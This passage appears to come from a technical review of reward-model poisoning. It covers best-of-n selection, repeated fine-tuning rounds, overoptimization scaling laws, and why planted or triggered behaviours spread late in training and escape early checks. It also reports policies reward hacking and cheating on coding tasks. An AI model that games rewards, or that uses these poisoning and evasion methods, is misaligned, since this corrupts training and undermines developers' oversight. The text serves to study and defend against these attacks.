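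A learned reward model makes the same error each time it scores the same text, and it tends to give similar texts similar scores. Its errors can average out across many unrelated responses, but the policy can still find and repeat responses that score too high. Rad and colleagues instead drew a new random error for every response, so a response that scored too high by chance would usually score lower when repeated.

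The errors also vary in size. A right-or-wrong grader can overscore a wrong answer by at most 1 point, the full reward for a correct answer. A learned reward model can overscore an answer by more than the difference between a good answer and a bad one. J doesn't reflect this because it measures only how often errors occur.

Finally, the errors depend on features of the text. El Mansouri and colleagues took two public reward models for maths, converted their scores to accept-or-reject verdicts, and estimated their error rates. AceMath-7B-RM had a = 2% and b = 39%, so J was 0.59. The other, built on Llama 3.1 8B, had a = 22% and b = 32%, so J was 0.46. The theory predicts better training with AceMath, but Qwen3-0.6B reached 72.6% with the Llama-based model against 70.9% with AceMath, and Llama-3.2-1B reached 64.0% against 52.5%. Inaccurate error estimates may partly explain this, because the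 team made the wrong answers for the calibration set by altering numbers in correct ones, and a policy's own mistakes may look different.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a grader's two error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. This would catch an untriggered attack once the target behavior became common, if the people checking the outputs recognized it as an error. A triggered attack would stay hidden unless the sample included enough prompts with the trigger and the developer calculated their error rates separately.

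## Best-of-n selection against a poisoned reward model

PPO and GRPO need many updates before a false reward changes what the policy writes, but best-of-n at inference needs none, because the user receives whichever response the reward model scores highest. The corruption can therefore take effect the first time the policy happens to produce the target behavior. A triggered attack also doesn't require developers to reuse the attacker's prompts for reinforcement learning, because any user who types the trigger activates the false reward.

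Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the reward model's scores, so it picks the top-ranked output whether the ranking is correct or poisoned. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, although in RLHF it can do worse than a less accurate one.

Attacks on other kinds of scorer have had large effects. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1% of the training data of a language model that grades other models' answers, and a single-token trigger then tripled the attacker's score. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports that backdoored rerankers, which order documents for a chatbot that looks up its answers, put the poisoned document first 96.9% of the time. In those attacks, the attacker also controlled the text that the scorer promoted. In best-of-n, the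 policy writes every candidate, so a poisoned reward model can only choose among the policy's own outputs.

### The limits of one selection

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution of the selected response. Let F(y) be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n responses scores no higher than y only if all n do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. If no two responses have the same score, the probability of selecting y is therefore

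π_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

The difference F(y) − F⁻(y) is π_ref(y), the response's original probability. The slope of xⁿ is at most n between 0 and 1, so selection makes a response at most n times as likely as it was, however large its false reward.

For a whole behavior with base rate p, the worst case is a reward model that ranks every target response above every other response. The behavior then appears in the output whenever at least one sample shows it. As for a GRPO group, the probability of that is

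1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a base rate of p = 1% and n = 32, this share is 27.5%. Exponential tilting reaches the same share when D/β is about 3.6, for example with a false reward of 1.1 points and β = 0.3. A larger false reward would raise the share under tilting but not under best-of-n, where 27.5% is the maximum unless the base rate or n rises.

| Base rate | n = 8 | n = 32 | n = 256 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
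| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 23% | 64% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 27.5% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 5.3% | 35% | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Best-of-n also has a bounded KL divergence from the reference policy. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 2.5 nats at n = 32. A policy within that bound could raise a behavior's probability from 0.1% to 46%, but best-of-32 can raise it to at most 3.2%. The n-fold cap on each response's probability is therefore the tighter limit for a rare behavior.

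Earlier papers treated the formula as the exact KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues disprove this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one scoring higher. In this example the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n rises. The formula is accurate only when the policy rarely writes the same response twice. A policy that refuses harmful requests with a stock sentence repeats the same response often, so on those prompts the formula could overstate how far selection has moved the output.

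### Competition for first place

When the false reward is modest, a response with the target behavior is selected only if it outscores the best honest response in the sample. Suppose the target behavior has a base rate of 1%, honest scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and every target response scores exactly 2 points above the honest average. At n = 32, the behavior then appears in 14% of outputs, about half the ceiling set by the chance that the sample contains a target response. At n = 256, it appears in 0.3%, below the base rate, because a sample that large almost always contains an honest response that scores higher.

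If the target scores instead vary as much as the honest ones, with the same 2-point average lead, the share is again 14% at n = 32, but it is 41% at n = 256 and keeps rising toward 100% as n grows. A developer who tested only n = 32 could not tell the two cases apart.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes the same contest between correct and incorrect answers. As n grows, the result depends on which group has more responses with extremely high scores. When scores are normally distributed, accuracy can eventually fall if the scores of incorrect answers vary widely. The paper derives a way to detect when n is too large, using only the reward scores. But it leaves open the case where incorrect answers score higher on average, which a successful attacker creates on triggered prompts.

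Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, so a false reward of 1,000 points has no advantage over one just large enough to win. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) show that best-of-n gives the exact optimum of a KL-penalized objective with β = 1/(n − 1), in which the reward is roughly the logarithm of the response's percentile among the reference policy's responses. They conjecture that this makes best-of-n more robust to reward hacking than standard RLHF. That is plausible when the reward model gives enormous scores to strange text, which a policy can exploit under a KL penalty. It doesn't help when scores are nearly equal, because a false reward of a hundredth of a point can then be enough to win.

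### Training on the selected responses

Reranking leaves the policy unchanged, so the base rate is the same for the next prompt. If developers fine-tune the policy on the selected responses and repeat the process, the effects of selection compound. Sessa and colleagues show that M rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to a single round with nᴹ samples, provided the policy learns each round's output distribution exactly.

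In the example with p = 1% and n = 32, the first round of training would raise the behavior's rate to 27.5%. The best of 32 samples from the new policy would then show the behavior 99.997% of the time, so a second round would bring the policy's rate close to 100%. Two rounds are equivalent to choosing the best of 1,024 samples from the original policy. A behavior that starts at 0.1% would reach 3.2% after one round, 64% after two, and nearly 100% after three.

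A small n offers little protection over many rounds. Sessa and colleagues recommend n = 2 with a reference policy that they update as training proceeds. Five exact rounds of this equal one selection from 32 samples, and ten rounds equal one from 1,024. Each round moves the policy at most 0.19 nats from its current reference, so the change looks small, as it also does when the reference policy is reset under a KL penalty.

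Fine-tuning copies the selected distribution imperfectly. In Sessa and colleagues' summarization experiment with n = 8, a policy trained only to imitate the winners raised its reward percentile less than policies also penalized for responses that best-of-n would rarely select. The compounding formula therefore gives an upper limit for ordinary fine-tuning.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes another option, in which developers keep best-of-n at inference and train the policy to supply good candidates for it. The policy learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, and it does this more as n grows. Varied candidates improve the chance of finding an excellent answer, but they could also give a poisoned reward model more chances to select a response with the target behavior.

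### Best-of-Venom: 24 attacks over three rounds

In the main experiment on best-of-n training with a poisoned reward model, Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to make a model mention a chosen entity in a chosen tone. They tested six entities, each with a positive and a negative tone, on two datasets, for 24 combinations. They added 3,500 poisoned pairs (1%) to SHP, which contains about 349,000 preference pairs drawn from Reddit votes, and 2,000 (4.6%) to the smaller HH-RLHF dataset, which contains about 44,000. A language model wrote the poisoned replies by editing good replies to mention the entity.

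They also added the poisoned replies to the SFT data, where they made up 5.1% of the SHP examples and 2.3% of the HH-RLHF examples. So every attack raised the base rate as well as corrupting the reward model, and they never trained a policy with only the reward model poisoned.

The policy was an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model, and the reward model had 3 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote 32 replies to each prompt, the reward model chose the best, and the team fine-tuned the policy on the chosen replies. They counted an attack as successful if the share of replies that mentioned the entity in the intended tone tended to rise and reached at least 10% after the last round. By this standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded.

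The table shows selected results. The second column is the share of test pairs in which the poisoned reward model scored the poisoned reply above the reply people preferred.

| Target | Reward model prefers poison | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Pfizer, positive | 94.1% | 11.6% | 72.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| HH-RLHF, refugees, positive | 95.4% | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
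| HH-RLHF, Shell, negative | 86.7% | 1.5% | 5.1% | 18.5% | 52.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Coca Cola, negative | 71.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Pfizer, negative | 77.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| SHP, Coca Cola, positive | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| SHP, Shell, negative | 91.6% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

The same best-of-n procedure amplified some behaviors and diluted others. On HH-RLHF, the odds of a positive mention of refugees rose about 10,000-fold, while the odds of a negative mention of Pfizer ended where they began. On SHP, negative mentions of Shell became about half as likely, even though the reward model scored the poisoned reply higher in 92% of test pairs.

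Positive attacks were the most successful, with all six on HH-RLHF and two on SHP ending above 99%. The entity then appeared even in answers where it was irrelevant. For example, one poisoned model answered a question about academics with mental illness by praising Planned Parenthood.

The paper draws two thresholds from these results. The first is a starting rate of 5.3%. Every attack that started above it succeeded, but so did six that started lower, including the one on refugees, which ended at 99.7%. The second is a preference for the poisoned reply in 82.8% of test pairs. Below it, only the negative attack on Coca Cola succeeded, and it barely passed the 10% mark. Above it, three attacks failed, all with starting rates of 5.3% or less.

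These starting rates may overstate how often the SFT models wrote the target. The paper treats them as sampling rates when it sets the 5.3% threshold, but elsewhere it describes the same figures as shares of top-ranked replies. If the second description is right, the rates after SFT already reflect one round of selection by the poisoned reward model.

To be selected, a target reply needs a high pairwise preference rate, partly because it must outscore 31 others. If scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, a rate of 82.8% means that target replies score 1.3 standard deviations higher on average. A single target reply among 32 would then rank first 26% of the time. At 95%, the average rate for positive attacks on HH-RLHF, it would rank first 60% of the time.

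Results on the test pairs may also be a poor guide to how the reward model scores the policy's own text. Baumgärtner and colleagues looked at how the reward model ranked all 32 samples. The few samples that mentioned the entity ranked near the top where the attack worked, but were scattered through the ranking where it failed, as with Shell on SHP. The researchers suspect that in the failed cases the policy's mentions differed from the poisoned replies in the training data and so didn't receive the false reward.

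### Replacing the poisoned reward model with a clean one

To estimate the effect of poisoned SFT data alone, the team used a clean reward model to rerank the replies from each poisoned policy. The clean model chose few target replies after SFT or the first round, although the samples contained some. It chose them often only when most of the samples already mentioned the entity. The team did not fine-tune on the clean model's choices, so the test doesn't show whether several rounds of clean selection would have removed the behavior.

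A clean reranker can only choose among the sampled replies, so it eventually fails as training makes the target behavior nearly universal. By the same ceiling formula, if 90% of the policy's replies show the behavior, 32 samples include at least one clean reply on 97% of prompts. If 99% show it, 32 samples include a clean reply on only 27.5% of prompts.

The paper recommends using separate sources for the SFT data and the reward model's data. Its results support this more clearly on HH-RLHF, where a clean reward model preferred the poisoned replies over good ones in only 22% of pairs. On SHP, a clean reward model preferred them in 65% of pairs, so it favored this kind of text even without poisoning.

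### When more samples make the output worse

A developer normally chooses n to improve quality, without knowing that the reward model is wrong. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the amount of selection beyond which true quality falls while the reward model's score and the KL divergence keep rising. According to the paper, true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout as n grows.

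The claim that quality under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n increases, whatever the true quality of the responses, is too broad. Suppose that responses are good if their scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and worthless otherwise. The share of good outputs is 40% at n = 1, 60% at n = 3, 1% at n = 50 and 63% at n = 10,000, which gives two turning points. The claim holds when true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. A poisoned behavior that ranks above ordinary answers but below exceptional ones can violate that condition.

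Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the reward model's score disagree with true quality only among the highest-scoring responses. As n increased, the true quality of the selected response rose and then collapsed. They also trained small reward models on comparisons labeled by a larger one, with and without random flips in 25% of the labels, and again found cases in which extra samples lowered quality. Selection can exploit random errors as well as planted ones when they affect the highest-scoring responses.

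*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a robotics experiment that measured how much a faulty scorer reduces the benefit of selection. The experiment used a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short action sequences, and a simulator chose among them. The researchers introduced errors into the simulator's predictions and ran 60 tasks ten times each.

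Going from 1 to 75 candidates raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% with an accurate simulator, and to 47.0% with faulty ones. But adding candidates with the faulty simulators lowered safe completion on some tasks. On a group of tasks near simulated human hands, it fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. The team chose these tasks because they showed strong effects, so they don't indicate how common such reversals are.

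Filtering out actions that the simulator predicted to be unsafe did not solve the problem. With random errors in predicted object positions, the number of decisions where the filter passed an unsafe action rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. A filter that relies on the corrupted scorer misses the same errors as the selection does. Discarding responses that a poisoned reward model scores low would therefore not remove the target behavior.

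### Softer selection rules

Soft best-of-n draws n samples and returns one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ · score), where λ controls how strongly the score counts. At λ = 0 all n samples are equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Under soft selection, the effect of a false reward depends on its size. With p = 1%, n = 32 and tied honest scores, a false reward with λD = 2 raises the behavior's frequency to 5.9%, and one with λD = 4 raises it to 18%. Ordinary best-of-n raises it to 27.5% in both cases, and does so even for a lead of 0.01. Soft selection therefore weakens small false rewards the most, but it weakens honest differences of the same size just as much.

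Khalaf and colleagues found that soft selection with a well-chosen λ reached the peak quality without the later collapse. When the reward model differed from true quality on only the top 5% of responses, soft selection gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50 onward. In the robotics experiment, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% for one kind of simulator error, which Khattar and colleagues call a modest improvement, but no single setting worked best for every kind.

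Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which still picks the top-scoring response but randomizes the number of samples by drawing from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and adding 1. If the scores are uniformly distributed, which a developer can arrange by converting them to percentiles, the result is almost identical to exponential tilting, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 nats higher at equal average reward. A developer can thus approximate the KL-penalized optimum without training a new policy for every β.

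Randomizing the number of samples gives no protection by itself. If target responses always rank first, the behavior appears with probability 1 − (1 − p)e^(−μp). With p = 1% and an average of 32 samples, this is 27.4%, almost the same as best-of-32.

HedgeTune, the team's algorithm for choosing n, λ or μ, requires true quality scores for a set of responses, which the team suggests getting from a stronger but more expensive judge. If that calibration set contains no triggered prompts, HedgeTune would pick a setting that suits ordinary prompts and leave the attack in place. On triggered prompts, where the reward model scores harmful answers higher, the best setting could be λ = 0, which means no selection.

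*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) judges selection by how often its output beats another response in a comparison, rather than by average quality. Best-of-n is still open to reward hacking by this measure, and the paper proposes a variant that provably avoids it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) selects responses pessimistically using only one reward model.

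### Selection compared with training and prompt changes

Developers can also raise a score by rewriting a model's prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares this method with training and best-of-n. In one production system, a prompt change raised a judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge favored, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

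To compare the three methods exactly, Wahi built a model with only five possible outputs and two faulty scorers. Scorer A gives its highest scores to rare, poor outputs, and Scorer B overrates the most common output.

| Output | Base probability | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
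| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Average true quality starts at 0.31. Under scorer A, best-of-n raises it to 0.68 at n = 8, where output c wins most often. Quality falls to 0.49 at n = 32 and approaches 0.10 with thousands of samples, because output e then almost always wins. Exponential tilting, which represents training, peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting Wahi tested. A restricted family of changes, which represents prompt editing, ends at 0.60 because it cannot concentrate entirely on output e.

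Under scorer B, selection does harm from the start. At n = 4, the worthless output a wins 94% of the time, and average quality is 0.05. The restricted family does about as badly, ending at 0.04. The safest method therefore depends on where the scorer's error lies, and Wahi concludes that no universal ranking exists. Wahi calculated these results on an invented distribution and ran no language-model experiments, so they show that such outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

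Wahi also derives a limit on how much optimization can increase the average overscoring of outputs. If the scorer's errors span a range of M points, the increase is at most M · √(KL/2). For best-of-n at n = 32, the KL bound of 2.5 nats gives a limit of 1.1M, which is uninformative because the increase can never exceed M. At n = 4 the limit is 0.56M, so the guarantee is useful only for light selection.

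Real systems often use all three methods in sequence, and each step can raise the base rate for the next. Suppose a new prompt raises a target behavior from 0.1% to 1% of responses. Best-of-32 with a poisoned reward model could then raise that to 27.5% of outputs, compared with 3.2% under the old prompt, and fine-tuning on those outputs would train the behavior into the model's weights. The KL bound for best-of-n would not cover the whole change, because it measures distance from the model with the new prompt, not from the model the developers started with.

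## Why false rewards gain influence late in training

A model can improve for most of a training run and then get worse, even though the reward model stays fixed. Exponential tilting predicts this pattern when a poisoned behavior starts rare, because common good behaviors change first.

### Two features with the same reward

Suppose a reward model scores responses on only two features, adding w points for each one present. The clean feature, such as a direct answer to the question, appears in 30% of the reference policy's responses, while the poisoned feature, such as praise for a brand, appears in 0.1%. The two occur independently, so tilting multiplies the odds of each by exp(w/β).

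Suppose also that users gain w points from the clean feature and lose w points from the poisoned one. The table shows the optimum as the KL penalty weakens, along with the reward model's average score and the true quality in units of w.

| w/β | Clean feature | Poisoned feature | Reward model's score | True quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
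| 2 | 76% | 0.7% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 96% | 5% | 1.01 | 0.91 | 1.2 |
| 6.9 | 99.8% | 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 3.9 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 96% | 1.96 | 0.04 | 7.6 |

The log-odds of both features rise by the same amount in every row, but the clean feature reaches half of all responses at w/β = 0.8 and the poisoned one only at 6.9. A feature's frequency p changes at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 50%, so the clean feature spreads fastest early and the poisoned one late. The two rates are equal at w/β = 3.9, halfway between those two values, and true quality peaks there. The poisoned feature accounts for 7% of the rise in the reward model's score between w/β = 0 and 4, and 96% between 4 and 10.

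An early check would find little brand praise. At w/β = 2, a sample of 100 responses has a 48% chance of containing none. If the false reward applies only to the 5% of prompts that contain a trigger, a random sample of 100 responses would contain no brand praise about 70% of the time, even at w/β = 4.

Each row is the optimum for a different penalty, but the rows also describe the stages of a single run under the idealized optimizer, because stopping that optimizer early gives the optimum for a larger β. Plain gradient ascent separates the two features much further. Without a KL penalty, the clean feature reaches 96% after a training time of 33/w, when the poisoned feature is still at 0.1%. The poisoned feature takes about 1,010/w to reach half of all responses.

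### GRPO after the clean rewards tie

GRPO shortens that delay because it divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. Suppose each feature is worth 1 point and four of the eight responses in a group have the clean feature. If one of those four also has the poisoned feature, its score is 2 and its advantage is 1.98. Its advantage would be 1.00 without the false reward, so the false reward adds 0.98. Later in training, when all eight responses have the clean feature, the poisoned response's advantage is 2.65, all of it from the false reward.

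The tie amplifies a smaller false reward even more. If the poisoned feature is worth 0.1 points, it adds 0.14 to the advantage in the first group and 2.65 in the second, or 18 times as much. Under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it adds the same amount in both groups. In the two-feature example, responses tie on the clean feature in 6% of groups at the start of training and in 72% by the time 96% of responses have the feature.

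Ties also become more common in real training. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a group saturated when every response earns the maximum reward. During one GRPO run on maths problems, periodic checks found 443 newly saturated problems by step 80.

One of the remedies they tested adds a reward model's score, multiplied by a weight λ, to the checker's verdict. In a saturated group, where every answer gets the same verdict, GRPO cancels the verdicts when it subtracts the mean and cancels λ when it divides by the standard deviation. The reward model alone then determines the update, which is the same whether λ is 0.01 or 1. This remedy raised Qwen3-4B's average over eight benchmarks from 38.7 to 40.2, so developers have a reason to use it. If the reward model were poisoned, it would alone determine the updates on the problems that the policy had already mastered,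 however small λ was. They did not test a poisoned reward model.

Their most effective remedy would also reduce this magnification. They instructed the policy to write two deliberately wrong solutions for each saturated group of 8, and the average rose to 41.2. Suppose a reward model falsely gives one of the six correct answers an extra 0.1 points. That answer's advantage exceeds the other correct answers' by 0.23, compared with 3.02 in a fully saturated group, because the wrong answers keep the standard deviation large. Adding imaginary zero scores to the group would have a similar effect on the false reward. But every version of that method left Qwen3-4B performing worse than ordinary GRPO did, because it pushed up all the correct responses equally and taught the policy nothing about the differences between them.

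### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

Overoptimization was well known before anyone measured it carefully, because the measurement needs far more human judgements than researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which defined true quality and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized a GPT-3-style policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. Kwa and colleagues later tried to explain these OpenAI experiments.

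The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fit the change in the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and vary smoothly with the size of the proxy. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, which means a later and gentler decline. By these formulas, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The formulas also imply that best-of-n loses its entire gain at 4 times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. The team chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples and then confirmed its predictions at up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to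 d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Best-of-n improved and then damaged the policy at a lower KL divergence than PPO did. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy and its KL divergence grows only like log n, whereas each PPO step builds on the previous one. They calculated the KL divergence of best-of-n with a formula that Beirami and colleagues later proved to be only an upper bound, so the true difference may be larger. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

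They also varied the strength of PPO's KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, but every run followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. In their setup the penalty acted like early stopping, though they warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

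Light-tailed error that is independent of quality only slows improvement, so ordinary noise alone can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to responses that no longer resemble the proxy's training data. In the two-feature example, it comes from a rare feature with a consistent false reward. A plot of quality against KL divergence would have much the same hump shape in both cases, so the shape can't be used to tell whether anyone poisoned the data.

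Gao and colleagues also note that a very small but well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behavior within a small KL budget. A triggered attack is one such change.

### What later scaling studies change

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The largest of k such draws lies about s · √(2 log k) above the mean. A KL budget of K nats allows roughly the best of exp(K) responses, while M comparisons provide information about at most 2M responses. The smaller of these two numbers limits the gain:

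gain ≤ s · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Optimizing beyond log(1 + 2pM) nats can't raise this limit and risks overoptimization, so the paper recommends increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The team tested how the peak gold score depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak grew with √(log M) in every setting, including those where random noise changed about a third of the labels. The team used only best-of-n and exponential tilting on stored samples, and they name policy training as a next step.

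This rule could set the KL budget too high when the dataset is poisoned. Its derivation assumes that all the labels come from honest judgements, so more data always makes the proxy more trustworthy. If an attacker controls a fixed share of the pairs, the number of false pairs grows with the dataset, but the rule still raises the budget. If p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the recommended budget from 7.1 to 13.3 nats, but the maximum gain by only 37%. In the two-feature example, a budget of 7 nats is already enough to bring the poisoned feature to 89%.

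Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in win rates as the KL divergence grew, without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, using DPO and two similar methods, and GPT-4 judged the results. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fit these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula. The curve's exact shape is therefore weak evidence of which optimizer produced it.

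Runs with a loose KL budget often did best after only a quarter of one pass over the data. The decline therefore comes after the real gains, but it can still come early in a training schedule. In the same study, models followed answer length more closely when the KL budget was small. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity or a limited budget relies on simple features. The two-feature example offers another reason, because a small budget holds back rare false features more than common ones such as length.

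### Evidence from planted features

In several poisoning experiments, more optimization strengthened a planted behavior. Rando and Tramèr found this with a second PPO pass, Baumgärtner and colleagues usually found it with further best-of-n rounds, and Pathmanathan and colleagues found it with extra DPO epochs. These results compare a few widely spaced points. No published experiment seems to follow PPO or GRPO step by step against a reward model trained on poisoned preferences while also tracking a clean measure of quality.

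Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, come closest, although they added the false reward by hand. One language model graded each response against written criteria. A second checked for a chosen feature and added 0.5 to the score if it found one. Each run used one feature, which was either particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a fixed output format. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and healthcare tasks and logged the clean and false rewards separately.

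In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept climbing while the clean reward leveled off or fell. The team dated the onset of this divergence to the step at which the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had both passed set thresholds. The onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within the next 100 steps. The exception was the run with the fixed format, which Qwen3-4B produced correctly in only 66% of attempts even when prompted to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

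The onset came later when the planted feature was less common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones. The ratio of its odds in successful responses to its odds in unsuccessful ones, measured over the first 60 steps, was 0.53 and 0.57 in the two runs with onsets after step 450, and between 0.91 and 1.09 in the three with onsets before step 120. The features in the two-feature example are independent, which corresponds to a ratio of 1. Training spreads the planted feature if successful answers tend to contain it, and early training holds it back if they tend to lack it.

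In two runs the policy never adopted the planted feature, and the team suspects that the feature was too rare on those tasks for the policy to discover it in time. Rarity may also explain part of the pattern in onset times, but six runs are too few to separate its effect from that of the feature's conflict with good answers. A checker that looks for the feature in every response also rewards it more reliably than a reward model trained on poisoned pairs would, so with real poisoning the policy might adopt the feature later or less often.

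The late phase can cancel the benefit of training. On a healthcare benchmark, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted feature, and 36.1 after training with a planted reward for self-praise.

### Evidence from reward hacking that nobody planted

Policies also discover accidental loopholes, and more researchers have tracked these over the course of training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had seen examples of cheating during SFT almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning. In two Qwen models, cheating began to increase within 100 steps and peaked at 80–90% of responses. Llama 3.1 8B, which had seen the same kind of examples, never learned to cheat.

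Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 runs in which Qwen3 models solved programming problems that contained one of two loopholes. They define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploit the loophole. The starting rate of cheating did not alone determine the onset, since some models that cheated more at first took longer to reach it. Sampling more responses per prompt made the onset earlier, as the base-rate calculation predicts for any rare behavior. Presenting easy problems before hard ones also made cheating worse, and a better ordering of the same problems let training run 96.6% longer before the onset.

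Accidental reward hacking is an imperfect comparison for poisoning. A loophole replaces an honest solution, so the policy gains most from it on problems it can't solve. Praise for a brand, by contrast, can appear in an otherwise good answer, and its influence grows when the part of the score that reflects answer quality stops varying. Accidental hacking still supports the general claim that a rare rewarded behavior can stay hidden and then spread quickly, but it can't show when a poisoned behavior would spread.

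### Early stopping

In the two-feature example, the best point to stop is w/β = 3.9, where true quality is 0.91 and the poisoned feature appears in about 5% of responses. Early stopping works well there because the clean feature is common at the start and the poisoned one is rare.

Stopping early may even work better than a stronger KL penalty, although Gao and colleagues found the two equivalent. With a penalty chosen to bring the clean feature to 96%, the poisoned one settles at 5% if training runs long enough. Plain gradient ascent that stops when the clean feature reaches 96% leaves the poisoned one at 0.1%, because the policy has hardly sampled it. Gao and colleagues would not have seen this difference because they measured average quality against KL divergence. Shared weights and GRPO's scaling would both reduce the advantage of stopping early.

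The developer can't use the reward model's score to decide when to stop, because it rises throughout. A separate, clean judge can detect when average quality peaks, but that peak is misleading if the false reward depends on a trigger. In the two-feature example, if the false reward applies to only 5% of prompts, average quality peaks at w/β = 5.6, when 21% of triggered responses already show the poisoned feature. By w/β = 10, 96% of them do, but average quality has dropped only from 0.98 to 0.95, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

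A stopping point taken from an earlier run is unreliable too. Deng and colleagues ran each training recipe ten times and used five runs to predict the median onset of cheating in the other five, with an average error of 24%. Their simulator, which tracks how often each prompt produces correct, cheating and other responses, had an error of 11%. It learns from runs where the cheating is already labeled, so it couldn't forecast a behavior that the developer doesn't know about.

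*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probes the model for warning signs during training. On average, its warning score crossed a threshold near step 124, about 40 steps before cheating reached a sustained 25% of responses. The score predicted later cheating even at checkpoints where the current rate was low. To detect a poisoned behavior this way, a developer would first need to guess what to probe for.

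For some false rewards, stopping early limits the bias only by giving up quality. In *Alignment Tampering*, the biased responses were also the better ones, and judged quality rose together with the rate of bias under PPO, DPO and best-of-n.

Stopping training also leaves the poisoned reward model in place, so another round from the stopped model would compound the tilt, as resetting the reference policy does.

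## What reward ensembles and uncertainty penalties filter out

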